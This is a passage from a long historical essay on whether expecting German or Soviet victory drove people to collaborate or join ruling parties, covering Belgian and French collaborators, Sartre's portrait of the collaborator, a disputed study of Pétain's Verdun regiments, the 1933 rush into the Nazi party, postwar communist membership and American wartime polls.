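Hendrik de Man was president of the Belgian Workers' Party and one of the most famous socialists in Europe. On 28 June 1940 he wrote to the party's members to dissolve it. According to *Voorzitter De Man heft BWP op*, a Dutch summary of the letter, he argued that the war had brought down parliamentary government and the "capitalist plutocracy" of the so-called democracies. He saw this as a deliverance for workers, not a disaster, because a state strong enough to overcome the privileges of the rich could now create a new social order. In the English version quoted in Jacobin's *"Socialism From Above" and the Capitulation to Fascism* (2019), he told members not to resist Germany but to "accept the fact of its victory" and draw lessons from it. The socialist daily Vooruit printed de Man's address to the members (1940) on 6 July.

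De Man had not always deferred to events. He made his name in 1926 with a book on the psychology of socialism, which Dodge, in *Voluntaristic Socialism*, calls a comprehensive challenge to Marxism's hold on the continental labour movement. De Man argued that people became socialists out of wounded dignity and a sense of justice, and that no economic law would bring about socialism for them. According to Streven's *Over Hendrik de Man in 1940-'41* (1986), he thought Marxism had hardened into a dogma and paralysed the movement. These views should have made him one of the socialists of his generation least likely to treat a victory as proof that the winning side was right.

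His experience in government probably mattered more than his philosophy. In 1933 he drafted a Labour Plan to fight the Depression by putting credit and the main industries under state control. According to *Fire and Ashes*, a chapter on the campaign for the plan, when his party returned to power he dropped the promise to carry it out in full. He became minister of public works and unemployment in March 1935 and resigned as finance minister three years later. Septentrion, a French-language journal on the Low Countries, describes him as disappointed and bitter after that, and says he saw the German attack of May 1940 as the final assault on the existing system.

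De Man therefore already wanted a state that could override parliament and the banks. The defeat changed his mind about who could provide one. His argument has the same gap as Lindbergh's, since a country of eight million people can lose to one of eighty million whatever its form of government. He also treated the war as over while it was still going on. But he claimed that Germany's victory would serve social justice and European peace, which he had valued all along, not that Germany was right because it had won. Anyone could check his claim by watching what the Germans did.

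Hendrik de Man helped to set up a single trade union under the occupation, but the Germans distrusted him and banned him from speaking in public in the spring of 1941. That November he withdrew to the French Alps, while the German army was outside Moscow and still seemed likely to win. If he had joined only because he expected a German victory, he would have had no reason to leave at that point. Disappointed hopes for influence or for socialism would have given him good reason. His memoirs came out in 1941, and *Man, Hendrik (Henri) De* describes the 1948 version in its bibliography as significantly rewritten. The earlier book is the better guide to his motives, because he wrote it before Germany's defeat gave him a reason to recast them.

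### Déat and Drieu La Rochelle

On 10 July 1940, the French parliament met in the spa town of Vichy and voted 569 to 80 to give full powers to Marshal Philippe Pétain, the 84-year-old hero of the First World War. Defeat was only part of the cause. According to a review in La Vie des idées (2026) of a new history of the regime edited by Laurent Joly, the politician Pierre Laval worked relentlessly to bring down the Third Republic.

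Marcel Déat hoped to go further than Pétain. He had been a rising figure in the French Socialist Party until it expelled him in 1933, along with other "neo-socialists" who wanted a strong national state to manage capitalism. He admired de Man's plan and belonged for a time to a committee of anti-fascist intellectuals. In May 1939 he published a famous article, "Die for Danzig?", arguing against war with Germany over the city. So before the defeat he was an authoritarian socialist and an opponent of the war, but not a Nazi.

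At Vichy, Déat proposed a single party like those ruling Germany and Italy. He argued that France would get a decent place in a German Europe only if it carried out a similar revolution. This is an argument for joining early, since a partner who joins before the terms are settled can expect better ones. Pétain rejected the proposal. Déat moved to Paris, attacked Vichy in his newspaper as half-hearted, and in February 1941 helped found a collaborationist party, the Rassemblement National Populaire (RNP).

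Déat's bargain could work only if Germany won and Hitler wanted a partner. But Hitler preferred a weak France. He took over Alsace and part of Lorraine and kept well over a million French prisoners of war in Germany. In the notation used earlier, Déat was right in 1940 to think that *p*, Germany's chance of winning, was high, but he badly overestimated *R*, the reward for supporting it. Later he made a more high-minded argument, presenting the Nazi revolution as the continuation of the French one, much as Lindbergh had compared the two.

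The novelist Pierre Drieu La Rochelle had to change his views the least. He had been wounded in the First World War and left it convinced that France was in decline and that European nations were too small to survive between America and Russia. In the 1920s he hoped that the League of Nations might unite them. In 1934 he published *Socialisme fasciste*, and in 1936 he joined the Parti Populaire Français (PPF), which the former communist Jacques Doriot had just founded. He left it early in 1939. After the defeat he decided that Hitler would unite Europe, and under the occupation he edited the country's leading literary review, the Nouvelle Revue Française.

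German victory can't have made Drieu a fascist, because he had called himself one six years earlier. But being a fascist didn't require him to collaborate, and some French fascists wanted a strong France that could fight Germany. Drieu served Germany because the defeat persuaded him that a fascist Europe would be German, and that he should accept this.

### Sartre's portrait of the collaborator

Jean-Paul Sartre tried to describe the typical collaborator in "What Is a Collaborator?", published in 1945 in a French newspaper in New York. He compared collaboration to crime and suicide, as something present in every society that only certain conditions bring out. He thought collaborators came from the margins of the big parties, the press and the arts, and had never felt at home in French society. Déat and Doriot were among his examples. He did not think collaborators came from a single class,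 and he did not equate them with fascists, since some fascists had refused to work with the Germans while some socialists and pacifists had agreed to.

The essay is mainly about how such people reasoned. They called themselves realists. Sartre thought they confused having to submit to a fact with approving of it, so they treated Germany's victory as right because it had happened. He added that they looked at the present from an imagined future. A collaborator in 1941 would picture a historian of some later century who saw the fall of France as a necessary step towards a united Europe, and would adopt that historian's calm. Popper, in the same year as the essay, also objected to judging the present by the standards of whoever will rule later. Sartre's version is more psychological, since he thought that treating the occupation as already past made it easier to bear.

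In *The Ethics of Ambiguity*, Simone de Beauvoir (1947) criticised intellectuals who had tried to stay above the struggle and view the occupation impartially. She wrote that this attitude is legitimate towards Athens or Sparta, because nobody can now choose a side there. But "the present is not a potential past", and someone who treats it as one is still making a choice. This seems right, and it applies to de Man's phrase about accepting the fact of victory. In June 1940 the outcome was still partly open, and whether the victory became permanent depended on how many people accepted it.

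Sartre had reasonable evidence about writers, because he had lived in occupied Paris and could read what Drieu and others had published there. He noticed how often they described France and Germany as a woman and a man. But he attributed a feminine psychology to collaborators in general and claimed that homosexual circles in Paris had supplied many recruits. He offered no figures for either claim, and a few authors' metaphors are not evidence about the thousands of shop assistants, policemen and veterans who joined the same parties.

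Sartre's claim about the margins holds up better, though it is far from a rule. Déat and Doriot had lost their places in large parties, but de Man led one of Belgium's main parties. *Les relations Léopold III* (Nachtergaele, 1978) describes him as King Leopold's confidant and political adviser during the campaign of May 1940. Sartre was writing about France, but if the president of a governing party can reason this way, being an outsider does not explain it.

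Sartre also had an interest in portraying collaborators as a peculiar kind of person, since this made everyone else look better. He had staged two plays in occupied Paris, and both had to pass the German censor. The English translator of his *Paris sous l'Occupation* (1944) sees that earlier essay as an attempt to justify his country's inactivity, and remarks that outright collaboration was rare but resistance was far less common than in later myths.

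### State collaboration, collaborationism and accommodation

In a 1968 article, the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann distinguished collaboration for reasons of state from collaborationism, a distinction most historians still use. As the government of a defeated state, Pétain's Vichy regime dealt with Germany to bring prisoners home, keep its own police and administration, and get easier terms. Collaborationists such as Déat openly wanted Germany to win and France to imitate it. Hoffmann knew the distinction was not clear-cut, since Vichy also offered the Germans things they had not asked for, and some collaborationists were only after money.

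Both kinds of collaborator relied on the forecast of German victory, but in different ways. In 1940 Pétain and the people around him thought Britain would soon give in, and historians often explain their policy by this belief. If Germany was going to dominate Europe for decades, a government could reasonably try to get along with Germany without admiring it. Such a policy loses its purpose once the forecast fails, but a collaborationist who wants Germany to win has a reason to work harder when it is losing.

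The Swiss historian Philippe Burrin added the wider category of accommodation in *La France à l'heure allemande* (1995). Railwaymen kept the trains running because the French also needed them. Manufacturers took German orders, publishers submitted their lists to the censor, and professors kept lecturing. Some had no real choice and others saw an advantage, so accommodation could gradually become collaboration. Sartre's plays belong somewhere in this category.

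Senior civil servants had an influence out of proportion to their number. Franck (1942) thought that collaboration would have been much more difficult, perhaps impossible, without the silent consent of the highest French officials. In 1941 Vichy required judges to swear an oath to Pétain. Only one, Paul Didier, refused, and the regime dismissed and interned him. The other judges cannot all have sworn because they expected Germany to dominate Europe, since they also had careers and families to consider and the oath was to a French marshal.

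### How many people joined

Far fewer people joined collaborationist movements than adapted to the occupation. The largest list of active French collaborators, which French military intelligence compiled around the end of the war, has 95,314 entries, or roughly one for every 420 people in a population of about 40 million. It includes 17,968 members of Déat's RNP, 15,404 members of the Milice (a paramilitary force that hunted resisters and Jews) and 5,274 people who worked for the Gestapo.

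The list is incomplete. It includes 9,403 members of Doriot's PPF, but historians estimate that the party had between 40,000 and 50,000. If the list missed four out of five people in every organisation, the true total would be nearly 480,000, or about 1.2 per cent of the population. The French state later recognised some 426,000 people as members of the Resistance. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because resisters gained honour and benefits from being recognised and collaborators did not. But on any plausible count, the great majority of French people belonged to neither group.

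These numbers make it hard to argue that expecting a German victory was enough to make people join. If only half of France's roughly 28 million adults expected it in 1940, fewer than one in 29 of them joined a collaborationist organisation or worked directly for the Germans at any time in the next four years, even using the generous total of 480,000. Some of those who joined had other reasons, and some joined when Germany was already losing. The expectation may have done far more to produce accommodation than to make people join.

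Vichy's policy of collaboration had far more supporters than the collaborationist parties had members. Vichy's censors read about 300,000 private letters a week, and their reports suggest that 20 to 30 per cent of the population still favoured state collaboration after the Allies landed in North Africa in November 1942, though people who suspected that their letters were being read may have written what was safe. Support for Pétain himself was higher and lasted longer. Many people evidently trusted him without liking his policy, so they may have followed him for that reason and not because they expected Germany to win.

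### The towns that served under Pétain at Verdun

In *Heroes and Villains*, Cagé, Dagorret and two other economists (2023) tested whether places whose men had served under Pétain at Verdun, the ten-month battle that made him famous in 1916, later produced more collaborators. Places that liked Pétain might have differed from the rest all along, but the army's rotation system offered a way around this problem.

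Pétain commanded at Verdun from 26 February to 1 May 1916. He sent regiments to the front for short spells and then rested them, so a large part of the French infantry passed through. The high command chose which regiments went, and it did so according to military need. Most regiments had originally recruited from a particular area. Some areas therefore had men at Verdun under Pétain, while others had men there a few months later, under generals who inspired less affection. The full account of the method is in a working paper, Cagé and colleagues (2020), which covers 34,947 municipalities. The main equation is roughly

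log(collaborators per head) = *α* + *βV* + *γP* + controls.

Here *V* is the share of a municipality's regiments that fought at Verdun at any time, and *P* is the share that fought there under Pétain. The controls include population, votes in the 1914 election and the *département*, so the regression compares similar municipalities in the same part of France. *γ* was 0.069, which means that municipalities had about 7 per cent more collaborators per head if all their regiments had served under Pétain. *β* was close to zero, so fighting at Verdun under another commander made almost no difference.

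The economists ruled out several other explanations. The two sets of towns had voted alike before the First World War and lost similar shares of their men in it. Serving under Pétain before Verdun had no measurable effect, and neither did serving under Ferdinand Foch, the other great French marshal, who died in 1929. By 1936 the Pétain towns were voting further to the right. The difference appears among women and men too young to have fought, which suggests that veterans influenced their families and neighbours.

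They also tried to separate bandwagoning from inherited loyalty, using 13,297 collaborators who had moved away from their birthplaces. Newcomers to a Pétain town were more likely to collaborate wherever they came from, and more likely still if they were born in another Pétain town. The influence of birthplace suggests that people carried values with them, since it should not matter where newcomers were born if they only copied their neighbours. The influence of residence could reflect imitation, but like-minded people may also have moved to the same places.

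Profit is harder to rule out as a motive. Cagé and colleagues reasoned that if people collaborated for money, the effect should be strongest for economic collaboration, but they found it about as strong for parties, paramilitaries and German organisations. However, a post in a party or militia could also pay. Their list also includes only 1,550 economic collaborators, a tiny fraction of the French people who did business with the Germans. Another result suggests that opportunity mattered. The share of collaborators was 6 to 7 per cent lower in the zone Vichy governed than in the zone the Germans occupied from the start, where it was easier to work for them.

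French historians attacked the study before the economists published the final version. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) reports the dispute in a blog post also called *Heroes and Villains*. The critics pointed out that by the time of Verdun, the army had mixed recruits from different areas. Among infantrymen of the 1914 class who were recruited through the Châteauroux office and died before the end of 1916, only 10 per cent were serving in the town's own regiment. The economists replied that mixing weakens the measured effect, so the real one must be larger. Gelman accepted that this holds on average if the mixing was unrelated to later collaboration. But other regional differences can also more easily obscure a weaker effect.

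The list of collaborators worried Gelman more. It averages only 2.42 names per municipality, so the study may have measured where the compilers had good informants. *Heroes and Villains* partly answers this in its appendix, which replaces the list with names from American wartime intelligence and a separate register of French volunteers for the Russian front, and still finds an effect of about 6 or 7 per cent. This makes it less likely that a quirk of one list explains the result, but it doesn't address the mixing of recruits. Gelman also cites the sociologist David Weakliem, who thought the evidence was weak at best.

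Even if the result is sound, the effect is small. The Pétain towns had about 61 per cent of the listed collaborators, so removing a 7 per cent excess from them would shorten the whole list by about 4 per cent. This figure leaves out much of Pétain's influence, which reached every town in France by radio and newspaper. Every municipality also heard about the defeat of 1940, so comparing municipalities cannot measure how far a belief in German victory raised collaboration in all of them. The study shows that trust in a leader may have affected who collaborated, but it cannot show how many people would have collaborated if they had expected Germany to lose.

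### Who changed sides when Germany began to lose

Kennan's remark about bandwagons suggests checking whether support for collaboration fell around the time of the Allied landings in French North Africa on 8 November 1942 and the German surrender at Stalingrad on 2 February 1943. Public opinion did move in that direction. According to *Vor und nach Paxton*, a German article on the study of Vichy, the American historian Robert Paxton found that most of the population backed Pétain in 1940 and that a majority leaned towards the Resistance only from the winter of 1942–43.

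But more changed that winter than Germany's fortunes. On 11 November the Germans occupied the southern zone, removing the main thing state collaboration had seemed to protect. In February 1943 Vichy began to conscript young men to work in Germany, and many fled to the hills to avoid it. A peasant's son who joined the Resistance that spring may have concluded that Germany would lose, or he may simply have refused to go and work there.

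Officials who had collaborated for reasons of state were the most ready to leave. Admiral François Darlan, who had headed Pétain's government and offered Germany military concessions in 1941, happened to be in Algiers when the Allies landed. Within days he ordered French troops to stop fighting them and took charge of French North Africa with American support. Maurice Couve de Murville, a senior finance official who later became de Gaulle's foreign minister, left for Algiers in March 1943. Colonel Paul Paillole, to whom Cagé and colleagues attribute the list of collaborators, had served in Vichy's counter-intelligence and joined the Free French after the Germans occupied the south. But he had worked secretly against German spies since 1940, so he hardly changed sides by joining them.

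Most of the leading collaborationists stayed loyal to Germany even as it was losing. Déat became minister of labour in March 1944, fled to Germany that summer and later died in hiding in an Italian convent. Doriot fought on the Russian front and died in Germany in February 1945, when Allied aircraft attacked his car. In Belgium, Léon Degrelle, who led the fascist Rex party, announced in January 1943 that French-speaking Belgians were a Germanic people, two weeks before the German army at Stalingrad surrendered. He kept fighting for Germany until the end of the war.

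Some of this was conviction, but they also had little to gain by leaving. Let *s* be the share of the penalty *L* that a person could escape by changing sides. The expected benefit of leaving is (1 − *p*)*sL*. When *p* has fallen to 0.2 and *L* is 10 units, leaving is worth 7.2 units to someone with *s* at 0.9 and 0.4 to someone with *s* at 0.05. Darlan could offer the Allies an army and a territory, so they overlooked his record. A young French royalist shot him six weeks later. Pierre Pucheu, a former Vichy interior minister, arrived in North Africa in 1943 hoping to fight the Germans, but he had nothing comparable to offer. The French authorities there tried him and had him shot in March 1944. After that, no prominent collaborator could expect much from changing sides late.

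People who joined after Stalingrad are better evidence, because they still had a choice and few can have thought they were joining the winning side. Vichy created the Milice on 30 January 1943, three days before the German surrender at Stalingrad, so about one in six people on the intelligence list belonged to a force that did not exist while Germany was clearly winning. Some had come over from an earlier veterans' organisation. Others wanted pay, a gun, or a way out of labour service in Germany. Many feared a communist takeover, and a German retreat made that fear stronger. A few may have drifted in, like the young peasant in Louis Malle's film *Lacombe, Lucien* (1974), which Jankowski discusses in *In Defense of Fiction*. He tries to join the Resistance, is turned down, and falls in with the local Gestapo auxiliaries one night.

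The economists explain such loyalty by arguing that people who had staked their reputation on Pétain had more to lose by deserting him with each year that passed. They report that the Pétain towns produced 8 per cent fewer fighters for the rural Resistance in 1943–44, but had produced more members of the early intelligence and escape networks. Admiration for Pétain as the victor of Verdun could apparently lead a patriot toward either collaboration or resistance until the regime's choices became unmistakable.

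Drieu comes closest to Orwell's idea of a man who admires whoever is winning, although his conduct did not follow the winning side. In 1941 he thought Hitler would unite Europe. In June 1944, with the Allies in Normandy and the Red Army advancing, he wrote in his diary that his last thoughts were turning towards Moscow and communism. But he had rejoined Doriot's party in November 1942, just as Germany's prospects collapsed. Near the end of the war he neither fled nor tried to befriend the communists, and he killed himself in March 1945.

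Joseph Darnand, who led the Milice, had served under Pétain at Verdun, received a medal from him in 1918 and fought bravely against the Germans in 1940. According to Cagé and colleagues, he was still approaching the Resistance in 1943, the year he swore an oath to Hitler and joined the Waffen-SS. Two days before his execution in 1945, he wrote to de Gaulle that his men's only mistake was "to have been faithful to a great soldier". He was pleading for their lives and naturally gave the most honourable motive he could, but he did not say that they had thought Germany was bound to win. When Pétain complained to Laval about the Milice's crimes in August 1944, Darnand replied that the marshal had encouraged him for four years and had begun to object only now that the Americans were at the gates of Paris.

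## New party members, opinion polls and governments

Joining was far more common in Germany than in occupied France. By the middle of 1933 about one German adult in twenty belonged to the Nazi party, and most of them were newcomers. In France, even on a generous count, only about one adult in sixty ever belonged to a collaborationist organisation or was in German service during the occupation. Membership files, elections and polls cover millions of people, so they can show how far whole populations moved towards an apparent winner, but they are much weaker evidence of why people moved.

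### The rush into the Nazi party

Jürgen Falter, a German political scientist, has spent decades sampling the Nazi Party's central card index, most of which survived the war. Falter (2013), in *Die "Märzgefallenen" von 1933*, puts membership at about 850,000 in January 1933 and just under 2.5 million by mid-year. He also cites William Sheridan Allen's history of Northeim, a small town where the party had about 100 members at the end of January, 400 in early March and 1,200 on 1 May. By then about a fifth of the town's adults had joined, far more than the national average.

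Joining had also followed the party's fortunes before it could hand out government jobs or send the police after its opponents. Its vote jumped from under 3 per cent to over 18 per cent at the election of September 1930. Some 75,000 people joined in the next three months, compared with about 50,000 in the previous three. The number of new members peaked at the end of 1931 and had fallen back to about 75,000 a quarter by the end of 1932, when the party had lost votes and many people expected it to fade. The programme had not changed, so the prospect of success evidently mattered. But unemployment was also rising for much of this period, and someone who joined in 1930 could already hope for a post if the party won.

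Hitler's appointment as chancellor on 30 January 1933 had little immediate effect on how many people joined the Nazi Party nationally. Falter's sample implies about 27,000 new members in January and 31,000 in February. Bosshart, Deter and colleagues (2026), in *Hysteresis and Selection in the Rise of Fascism*, used a computer model to read the surviving cards of about 11 million members, and also found that the surge came only after the election of 5 March. By then the government had arrested Communist leaders and suppressed much of the opposition, and Goebbels had written in his diary in late February that once-hostile policemen were "now all Nazis". Within days of the election, the government had also put its own commissars in charge of the German states.

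However, the party gave most people who applied between the March election and the closing of the rolls the same joining date, 1 May. Its Munich office was still processing their applications in 1936. Some 1.6 million cards carry the 1 May date, and they don't show whether a person applied the morning after the election or waited until the last week of April.

The closing date itself must have brought many people in. On 19 April the party treasurer announced that admissions would stop on 1 May, because Hitler feared that opportunists would swamp the movement. In the 1920s he had written that a revolutionary party needed only a fighting minority of 600,000 to 800,000. In the short run the announcement had the opposite effect. Until then a cautious person could wait, with little to lose, to see whether the new government lasted. Now he had to decide within eleven days or risk being shut out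 for years, so he might have applied even if his opinion of Hitler's chances had not changed.

### Opportunists, the pressured and the convinced

People who joined in 1933 had more to lose than earlier members. Their median age was 34, compared with 28 for those who had joined in the previous two years, and 62 per cent were married, compared with 45 per cent. The share of manual workers fell from 41 to 33 per cent, while that of salaried employees and civil servants rose from 21 to 30 per cent. According to the party's own census, the number of civil servants who were members grew from about 44,000 to 179,000, and the number of teachers from 13,000 to 71,000. Soon 30 per cent of teachers were members, but only about 7 per cent of all working people.

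Officials had an obvious reason to join the Nazi Party quickly. A law of 7 April 1933 allowed the government to dismiss Jews and political opponents from the civil service, and party membership offered some protection as well as a better chance of promotion. Falter calls their behaviour rational and compares it with the way German officials still join the winning party after a change of government. But membership cards don't show whether a teacher joined out of fear of dismissal or in the hope of becoming headmaster.

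Some officials may also have supported the Nazis for years before joining. From 1930 to 1932 Prussia, by far the largest German state, forbade its civil servants to join the party, and Allen found people in Northeim who had long wanted to join but had not dared. The party could have grown as much as it did in the spring of 1933 without converting any opponents. Nearly 14 million people had voted for it in July 1932, when it had fewer than a million members. If one in eight of the Nazi voters outside the party had joined the following spring, they would have accounted for the whole increase.

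Allen lists many motives for joining the party in Northeim. Some people wanted to profit from the new regime, and others to protect their families or keep their jobs. Employers, friends and wives pressed people to join, and the party more or less ordered a few prominent men to, including the local newspaper's editor. Some went along with everyone else. A few said they wanted decent people in the party. Local leaders turned some applicants down for being too obviously opportunistic, which suggests that opportunism was common enough to bother them.

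Falter separates these groups mainly by when they joined. In a later book, *Junge Kämpfer, alte Opportunisten* (2016), he concludes that opportunists and free riders probably made up the great majority of members from the middle of 1933. He regards people who joined before 1933, and especially before the electoral success of 1930, as believers. The change in members' age and occupation supports him, as does the journalist Sebastian Haffner, who recalled many newcomers who were not Nazis by conviction but wanted a career. Yet Haffner also remembered a widespread feeling in 1933 of deliverance from democracy. Someone who shared that feeling in April may have been a sincere late convert, so the date of joining can only suggest a motive.

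The date someone joined the Nazi party can be misleading about why they joined. Falter gives an example from his own family in *Es gab keinen Zwang, in die NSDAP einzutreten* (Seeler, 2026), an interview with Der Spiegel after the magazine put the card index online. His grandfather, a schoolteacher and well-known opponent of the Nazis, gave in and joined in 1940 after the mayor had summoned him twice and threatened him with dismissal if he didn't. A historian who had only his card might conclude that he joined because the conquest of France impressed him.

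Falter doesn't count this as compulsion, since his grandfather could have given up teaching and opened a tobacco shop. He reports similar pressure on trainee teachers, whose headmaster told them they needed to be members to become civil servants, and on workers who stood to lose their company flats. He has found no evidence that the party enrolled anybody without their knowledge. Members could also leave, and TheArticle's *Who were the Nazis?*, a review of his later work, reports that 760,000 resigned, almost half a million of them during the dictatorship. Some were long-standing members who felt that better-educated newcomers had pushed them aside. But a shopkeeper could resign more safely than a teacher, so these resignations don't show that everyone who stayed did so willingly.

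In the spring of 1933, the Nazis became more likely to last, the rewards for supporting them grew, and holding back became more dangerous. Because these changes happened together, we can't tell from the surge in membership how much the pleasure of being on the winning side contributed. The small number of memberships dated soon after Hitler's appointment in January suggests that many people waited for the government to show its power before joining, although some of them may have applied in February and been given a later membership date.

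We also can't test the opposite, whether people stopped joining when Germany began to lose. The party had closed its rolls to most people again in 1942, and many of the later recruits were eighteen-year-olds whom youth leaders had recommended.

### Why some towns joined and others did not

News of Hitler's victory reached the whole country within hours, but the rate at which people joined the party varied widely from place to place. Bosshart and colleagues find that about 95 per cent of the variation in membership between municipalities was within counties, among places with the same regional history and often the same religion. The share of municipalities with at least one recorded member rose only from 48 per cent in January 1933 to 56 per cent in 1939, so nearly all of the newcomers joined in places where the party already had members.

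They then compared municipalities month by month from January 1932 to June 1934, using roughly the equation

*share* = *α* + *γ* + *δ*(*Post* × *Any*) + *β*(*Post* × *Z*).

Here *share* is the proportion of a municipality's population in the party, *α* allows for lasting differences between municipalities, and *γ* allows for the national trend. *Post* is 1 from March 1933 and 0 before. *Any* is 1 if the municipality had a member before then, and *Z* is 1 if it had a member with a particular occupation. The share rose by about 3 percentage points more in municipalities that already had a member than in those that had none. It rose by almost another point where one of the early members was a teacher. Doctors and policemen made a smaller difference, and the differences for pastors, industrialists and landowners could not be distinguished from chance.

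One would expect this pattern if people looked to their neighbours, particularly respected ones, before they joined. It fits a threshold model, in which each person joins once a certain number of others have. But Bosshart and colleagues call their results descriptive, and more ordinary explanations are possible. Applicants needed the approval of a local branch leader, so joining was easier where a branch existed. A village with a Nazi schoolmaster in 1932 may also have been more sympathetic to the party all along. Whatever the mechanism, a national forecast of victory cannot by itself explain why people joined in some villages and not in others.

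### Communist parties after the Soviet victory

After 1944, there was a similar rush into communist parties in eastern Europe. The early membership figures are rough, and party leaders had reasons to misreport them. In *Considerations on the Numerical Evolution and Ethnic Composition*, the historian Chiper describes the Romanian party of August 1944 as ridiculously small and says its leaders later avoided giving its exact size.

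| Country | Party members at the start | Party members later | Communist vote in a fairly free election | Soviet troops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | Fewer than 1,000 at the end of the war | About 710,000 in 1947; over 1 million in early 1948 | No such election | Stayed |
| Hungary | About 30,000 in February 1945 | About 500,000 in October 1945; over 1.1 million in June 1948 | 17 per cent, November 1945 | Stayed |
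| Czechoslovakia | 27,000 in May 1945 | Over 1.1 million in May 1946; about one adult in three by summer 1948 | 38 per cent, May 1946 | Left at the end of 1945 |

The 1948 figures for Romania and Hungary include Social Democrats who became members when the communists absorbed their parties, so fewer people individually chose to join than the figures suggest.

Romania comes closest to a pure case of power and opportunity. Country Studies, a series of handbooks from the US Library of Congress, attributes the communists' rise there to the Soviet occupation, and the party's growth to propaganda combined with political and economic pressure. Workers and intellectuals who wanted radical reform joined, but so did many opportunists, including, according to Country Studies, former members of the Iron Guard, the Romanian fascist movement. Few of those men can have come to admire communism so quickly.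 They had a past to hide, and party membership may have been their best protection.

In the early 1950s the Romanian party expelled about 465,000 people as hostile or nominal members, nearly half the membership it had claimed in 1948. This figure is a poor estimate of how many had joined for personal advantage, because the purges also removed sincere communists who had backed the wrong faction, and careful opportunists would have been good at looking loyal.

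The presence of Soviet troops does not seem to have been the main reason people joined communist parties. Soviet and American forces withdrew from Czechoslovakia about six months after the end of the war, yet by May 1946 over 1.1 million people had joined the party, roughly one for every seven voters, and 38 per cent of voters chose it. The ballot was secret, so voters had little to gain or fear from their choice, and much of this support was probably genuine. In Austria, where the Soviet army occupied the east, the communists won only about 5 per cent of the vote in November 1945.

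Connelly (2024), in *The Failures of Czech Democracy, 1918–1948*, traces Czech support for the communists partly to the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take the country's fortified borderlands. Many Czechs concluded that liberal democracy could not protect them, while the Soviet Union had done most to defeat Germany and had freed Prague. The future seemed to belong to the left, and even the non-communist parties agreed to ban their right-wing rivals and treat the communists as the leading force. Country Studies' *COMMUNIST CZECHOSLOVAKIA* also stresses disappointment over Munich and enthusiasm for the Soviet liberators.

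The belief that the world was moving left probably mattered here, but people had also learned a lesson about security, felt real gratitude and stood to gain materially. The communists held the ministries of agriculture and the interior, and the state was handing out the farms and houses of about three million Germans whom it was expelling. The party did especially well in the borderlands where most of this property lay.

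The mood of 1945 did not last either. According to Connelly, polls before February 1948 predicted a landslide for the non-communist parties. The historian Pešek found that the Communist Party in Slovakia had almost 200,000 members at the end of 1945, about 150,000 in mid-1946 after a screening, and close to 200,000 again by February 1948.

That month most of the non-communist ministers resigned, hoping to force an election, and the communists used the resignations to take over the state. Their "action committees" then drove opponents out of public positions. Kaška notes in *Prověrky členů KSČ v éře stalinismu* that by the summer every third adult held a party card. Communist rule now looked permanent, but people who refused to join could also lose their careers, as in Germany in 1933. The party's leaders thought they had let in almost anyone who asked, and their later screenings failed to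 undo this.

In the three countries, the expectation that the new rulers would last seems to have had the most effect when they already controlled jobs and could punish people. Czech support for the communists in 1945 and 1946 is the best evidence that this expectation had a wider appeal, but that support weakened while Soviet power in Europe was, if anything, growing.

### What Americans expected and what they would support

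Americans were in a different position in 1940, because Germany could neither hire nor arrest them. Gallup repeatedly asked them which side they thought would win the war. In September 1939, 82 per cent said the Allies and 7 per cent Germany. Nine months later, after the fall of France, about a third expected Germany to win, about a third still expected Britain to, and the rest did not know.

Support for resisting Germany rose in the summer of 1940, when it should have dropped if people tended to give way to an expected winner. Gallup asked whether every able-bodied young man of 20 should have to serve in the armed forces for a year. About 39 per cent said yes in October 1939, 50 per cent at the beginning of June 1940, and 64 per cent later that month, when France was asking for an armistice.

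These averages also imply that many people favoured conscription without expecting Britain to win. Even if everyone in the roughly 32 per cent who still expected a British victory favoured it, another 32 per cent of the public must have done so too, which is nearly half of those who did not expect Britain to win. The figure is approximate because the two questions went to different samples, but it rules out the idea that people who had lost confidence in Britain generally gave up on defending themselves.

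Helping Britain was different, since aid to a country about to surrender may be wasted. Gallup asked Americans which was more important, "to keep out of war ourselves" or to help England win, "even at the risk of getting into the war". About 36 per cent chose to help in May 1940, 52 per cent in September, 60 per cent at the end of the year and about two-thirds early in 1941. Much of the early increase came in August and September, while British fighter pilots were holding off the German air force. So Americans may have become more willing to help partly because Britain seemed able to survive.

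In April 1941 about four in five Americans said they would vote to stay out of the war. Yet 68 per cent told Gallup they would favour going in if it appeared certain that there was no other way to defeat Germany and Italy. The question implied that Britain would not win alone, and most people responded by choosing to fight. It is easier to choose war in a hypothetical question than in a real one, but the result is some evidence against bandwagoning.

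Hadley Cantril, a Princeton psychologist, analysed many of these polls in *America Faces the War* (1940) and later work. He concluded that events influence opinion more than words do. He also thought that when the public is closely divided or has no settled view, people tend to accept an accomplished fact. That rule would help explain bandwagoning, but Germany's conquest of France was an accomplished fact, and it made Americans more anxious to arm. Cantril favoured aid to Britain and privately supplied Roosevelt with poll results, so he was not a neutral observer.

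He also showed that small changes in wording could shift the results. In one experiment, about 13 per cent agreed that the United States should do more to help England and France, but about 22 per cent did when the question added "in their fight against Hitler". The samples also included too few women, poor people and black southerners, because interviewers chose whom to approach within set quotas and Gallup was trying to represent voters rather than all adults. These faults affect the exact percentages more than the trends, because Gallup kept using much the same methods.

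For *In Time of War* (2009), the political scientist Adam Berinsky reweighted the individual poll answers to correct for the sampling. He found that before Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt's supporters and opponents disagreed about the war, and the best-informed people on each side disagreed most. He concluded that people largely took their views from politicians they trusted. If so, many Americans may have supported aid because Roosevelt did, rather than because they had reasoned from a forecast to a policy. Wendell Willkie, his Republican opponent in 1940, also favoured aid and conscription, which would have limited the opposition.

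It would still be useful to know whether people who expected a German victory were less willing than others to help Britain. But even a strong correlation could not show whether their forecasts had shaped their preferences or the reverse. Orwell suspected that the preferences of Russia's English admirers had shaped their forecasts.

### Japan and the bus

The Japanese government did move towards Germany in the same months. Its army had wanted an alliance in 1938 and 1939, but the navy and several ministers feared that it would mean war with Britain and the United States. The cabinet debated the question until August 1939, when Hitler signed his pact with Stalin and the Japanese government resigned in embarrassment. Its successors kept out of the European war.

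The defeat of the Netherlands and France in May and June 1940 changed the debate in Japan. Neither country could still defend its rich colonies in south-east Asia, and Britain looked likely to fall next. "Don't miss the bus" became a popular slogan. On 16 July the war minister resigned and the army refused to name a successor, which brought down the cautious prime minister, Mitsumasa Yonai. Fumimaro Konoe replaced him on 22 July, with the pro-Axis Yosuke Matsuoka as foreign minister. Japanese troops entered northern Indochina in September, and on 27 September Japan signed the Tripartite Pact with Germany and Italy.

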